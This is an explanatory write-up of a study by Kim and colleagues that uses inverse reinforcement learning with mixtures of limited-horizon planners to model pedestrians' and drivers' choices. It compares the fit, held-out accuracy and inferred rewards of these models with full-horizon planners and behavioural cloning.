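Suppose someone is walking towards a reward of 4, with a reward of 10 two steps beyond it, and can take only one of them. The table gives the value of the smaller reward, then the larger, as the person gets closer, with the preferred one in bold.

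| Planner | 4 and 6 steps away | 2 and 4 steps away | 0 and 2 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step horizon, no discounting | **4** / 0 | 4 / **10** | 4 / **10** |
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | **0.52** / 0.47 | **1.44** / 1.30 | **4** / 3.60 |
| Present-biased, β = 0.4, δ = 0.9 | 1.05 / **2.13** | 1.30 / **2.62** | **4** / 3.24 |

The exponential planner prefers the smaller reward throughout. The present-biased planner initially plans to walk past the smaller reward to the larger one, but takes the smaller one on reaching it. The short-sighted planner initially plans to take the smaller reward, but later switches to the larger one.

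Kim and colleagues prove that no exponential discount factor can reproduce a cut-off, because δ^t is above zero at every delay, while a cut-off gives zero weight to everything beyond the horizon. The same argument applies to βδ^t.

Limited foresight can still look like present bias if the analyst sees only choices made on the day. In the one-off task with c = 8 and v = 10, someone who considers only today sees the cost but not the reward, and skips the task as the procrastinator did. Someone who considers today and tomorrow does the task on the day but refuses to commit to it a day ahead, when they can see only the cost. The present-biased person with β = 0.7 tends to commit a day ahead but skip the task on the day, so advance choices would separate these two.

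### One reward, several planners

In the road-crossing game, 52 people steered a figure to the top of a map, with 30 seconds per round and a bonus for finishing early. Hitting a car ended the round and deducted 100, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on the car's colour. The driving data came from an earlier experiment by Sang Ho Lee and colleagues, in which 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane road and earned points faster at higher speeds. About 72% of their rounds ended in a crash.

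Kim and colleagues used adversarial IRL. A neural network learns to distinguish a participant's moves from a simulated planner's, and in doing so assigns a reward to each action in each situation. The planner then learns to earn more of that reward, which makes its moves harder to distinguish from the participant's. The network and the planner take turns learning for thousands of rounds. In the standard version, the planner adds up all future rewards, discounting them by a factor of δ = 0.99 per step.

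The limited-foresight version trains four planners on one shared reward, separately for each participant. The pedestrian planners look 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead, and the driving planners 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps, which is 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Apart from a smoothing factor, a planner with horizon h judges a course of action by

r_0 + δ r_1 + … + δ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + δ^h V_h(s_h)

where r_i is the reward i steps from now, s_h is the situation after h steps, and V_h is the planner's own learned estimate of everything that follows.

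After training the planners, Kim and colleagues fit a router, a small network that decides how much weight each planner gets in each situation:

P(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

Here π_h(a | s) is the probability that the planner with horizon h takes action a, and p(h | s) is that planner's weight. If a two-step planner with weight 0.75 waits with probability 0.8, and a ten-step planner with weight 0.25 waits with probability 0.2, the predicted probability of waiting is 0.65.

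The last term in the planner's sum makes this cut-off much softer than the one in the table. Kim and colleagues note that if V_h were exactly right, the expected result would not depend on h. The planners differ because V_h is estimated from limited simulated experience, and h sets how much a planner relies on collected rewards rather than on that estimate. Limited foresight here is therefore a looser notion than failing to think beyond the next few steps.

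Kim and colleagues also cite route prediction in Google Maps as evidence that a short horizon can be enough. In Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the best limited-horizon model predicted the exact route for 50.3% of car trips, against 50.1% for the full-horizon version. But the horizon in that model only limits how far ahead it treats the driver's choices as noisy. Beyond the horizon, a planner that needs less computation still finds the best route to the destination, so the result is weak evidence about human foresight.

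### Predicting unseen rounds

All the pedestrians played the same 40 maps, and all the drivers played the same 22 traffic scenarios. Kim and colleagues set aside 8 maps and 4 scenarios before evaluating anything, balanced them for difficulty, and trained every model on the remaining rounds. The test therefore uses layouts that are new to the models, but the same people and rules.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of moves for which the model's most probable action was the one the person took. Loss is again the average negative log-likelihood. The last row, which is not a model from the study, gives the scores for ignoring the situation and always predicting the participants' average action frequencies, with the three rarer pedestrian moves treated as equally likely.

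| Model | Pedestrians: accuracy | Pedestrians: loss | Drivers: accuracy | Drivers: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full horizon | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| Single horizon (5 or 12 steps) | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Mixture, weights fixed for each round | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Mixture, weights vary with the situation | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Behavioural cloning (no reward) | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |
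| Average action frequencies | 41% | 1.27 | 79.4% | 0.77 |

The situation-dependent mixture beats the full-horizon planner on both tasks, with lower loss for virtually every participant. However, its loss is higher than that of the fixed frequencies on both. Drivers did nothing in 79.4% of the held-out steps, so always predicting "do nothing" would be more accurate than the mixture. For pedestrians, the mixture is far more accurate than the fixed frequencies, so it has learned something about when people move.

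The full-horizon planner's loss of 15.67 is almost ten times the loss from guessing evenly among the five actions, which is log 5 ≈ 1.61. The planner is overconfident and assigns almost no probability to some of the moves that people make. A single move with a predicted probability of one in a billion adds 20.7 to the total loss, about as much as 13 even guesses.

Most of the improvement in loss doesn't depend on the router. For pedestrians, a single five-step planner achieves 96% of it. For drivers, Kim and colleagues also tested the four planners with equal weights. In one training run, the loss was 4.39 for the full-horizon planner, 2.69 for the twelve-step planner, 1.53 for the equal mixture and 1.44 with the router. Equal weights help a lot because an action with almost no probability under one planner can still have a reasonable probability under another. The router matters more for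 accuracy. In the same run, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.0%, which is about a third of the total gain from the initial 62.4%.

Some of the drop in loss may reflect the full-horizon planner's overconfidence rather than people's limited foresight. Lowering α would make that planner less confident, but Kim and colleagues did not try this. Because lowering α would not change which action is most probable, overconfidence alone can't explain the planner's lower accuracy. The rise in accuracy from 54.9% to 61.0% with a single short horizon is therefore better evidence for limited foresight than the much larger drop in loss.

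### Why this is not a test of present bias

Every planner in the study uses a discount factor δ fixed at 0.99 per step, which for the drivers means discounting by about 5% per second. This is only a technical setting, and it would be absurd as a description of anyone's preferences. None of the models has a present-bias parameter β or a hyperbolic discount function.

An exponential planner with a free δ would have been a useful comparison. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, infer one reward shared by all demonstrators and a separate discount factor for each. They note that this is difficult because more rewards fit the behaviour when the discount factors are unknown.

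The games would probably be a poor test of present bias in any case. A round of road-crossing lasts at most 30 seconds, and the points turn into money only afterwards. If "the present" lasts an hour or two, as it may judging from the payments in Nairobi, the whole round falls within it and β has no effect. Both groups also made choices about delayed money, but Kim and colleagues do not report whether people who discounted money steeply had shorter inferred horizons.

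Kim and colleagues compare the inferred horizons with questionnaire answers. More anxious pedestrians had horizons that varied less between situations, with a correlation of −0.295 (p = 0.033). But this result depends on how long the router was trained, and they chose that length partly because it gave similar results across repeated training runs. A router trained for less time predicted the held-out moves better, with a loss of 1.50 instead of 1.58, and its correlation with anxiety was only −0.08. A correlation of −0.24 also appeared in simulations where the weights did not depend on the situation. The inferred horizon may reflect some stable difference between people, but the correlation is weak evidence that they differ in how far ahead they look.

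### The best predictor has no reward

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the person's next action directly from the situation, without a reward or a planner. It has by far the lowest loss on both tasks, so an analyst who chose models by held-out likelihood alone would pick it, even though it gives no estimate of what people want.

One reason to infer a reward anyway is that it can describe behaviour much more compactly than a policy, an argument Rawat and Rust quote from early work on IRL. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a reward attached to each stretch of road works for any destination, whereas a learned policy has to specify what to do at every junction for every destination. A reward also lets an analyst work out how behaviour should change when incentives do, whereas the cloned policy would predict the same moves as before even if the experimenters doubled the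 bonus for finishing early.

Cloning also does less well when it has to play a whole round. Participants cleared the road, overtaking every car, in 14.6% of the held-out driving rounds. The cloned policy's clearing rate differed from theirs by an average of 14.1 percentage points, which suggests that it almost never cleared the road. The mixture was somewhat closer, at 11.9 points. Barnes and colleagues mention a known weakness of cloning that may explain this: small errors lead to unfamiliar situations, where the policy makes more errors.

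These advantages depend on having the right reward, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that theirs is right. They treat it as a description of a participant within one game and do not apply it to games with different rules. They also set part of the objective themselves instead of inferring it from behaviour. While training the planners, they added a reward for how a round ended, worth up to 100 for a successful crossing and −50 for crashing the car.

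### A large gain in fit, a moderate change in reward

The shared reward and the full-horizon planner's reward were fairly similar. Across situations and actions, their average correlation within a participant was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Some of the difference comes from randomness in training. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same model from a different starting point, the original and retrained rewards correlated at about 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.87 for drivers. Changing the planner therefore altered the reward about as much as retraining did for drivers, and slightly more for pedestrians.

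This is reassuring for an analyst who is unsure about the planner, but a high correlation can hide important errors, such as errors of scale. If an exponential analyst underestimated every delayed reward by 30%, as in the one-off task, the inferred delayed rewards would correlate perfectly with the true ones, but the analyst would still conclude that some worthwhile tasks were not worth doing.

It can also hide disagreement about a few important decisions. Kim and colleagues converted the rewards for the five actions into softmax probabilities and compared how strongly each reward favoured moving forward over waiting. In eight of ten kinds of situation, the two rewards differed by no more than about 8 percentage points. The largest difference arose when the pedestrian was off the road and a car was very close, where the full-horizon reward favoured moving forward by 20 points and the shared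 reward by only 5. In that situation, a mistake about someone's values could lead to them being hit by the car. Kim and colleagues had no independent record of what the participants wanted, so they could not show which reward was closer.
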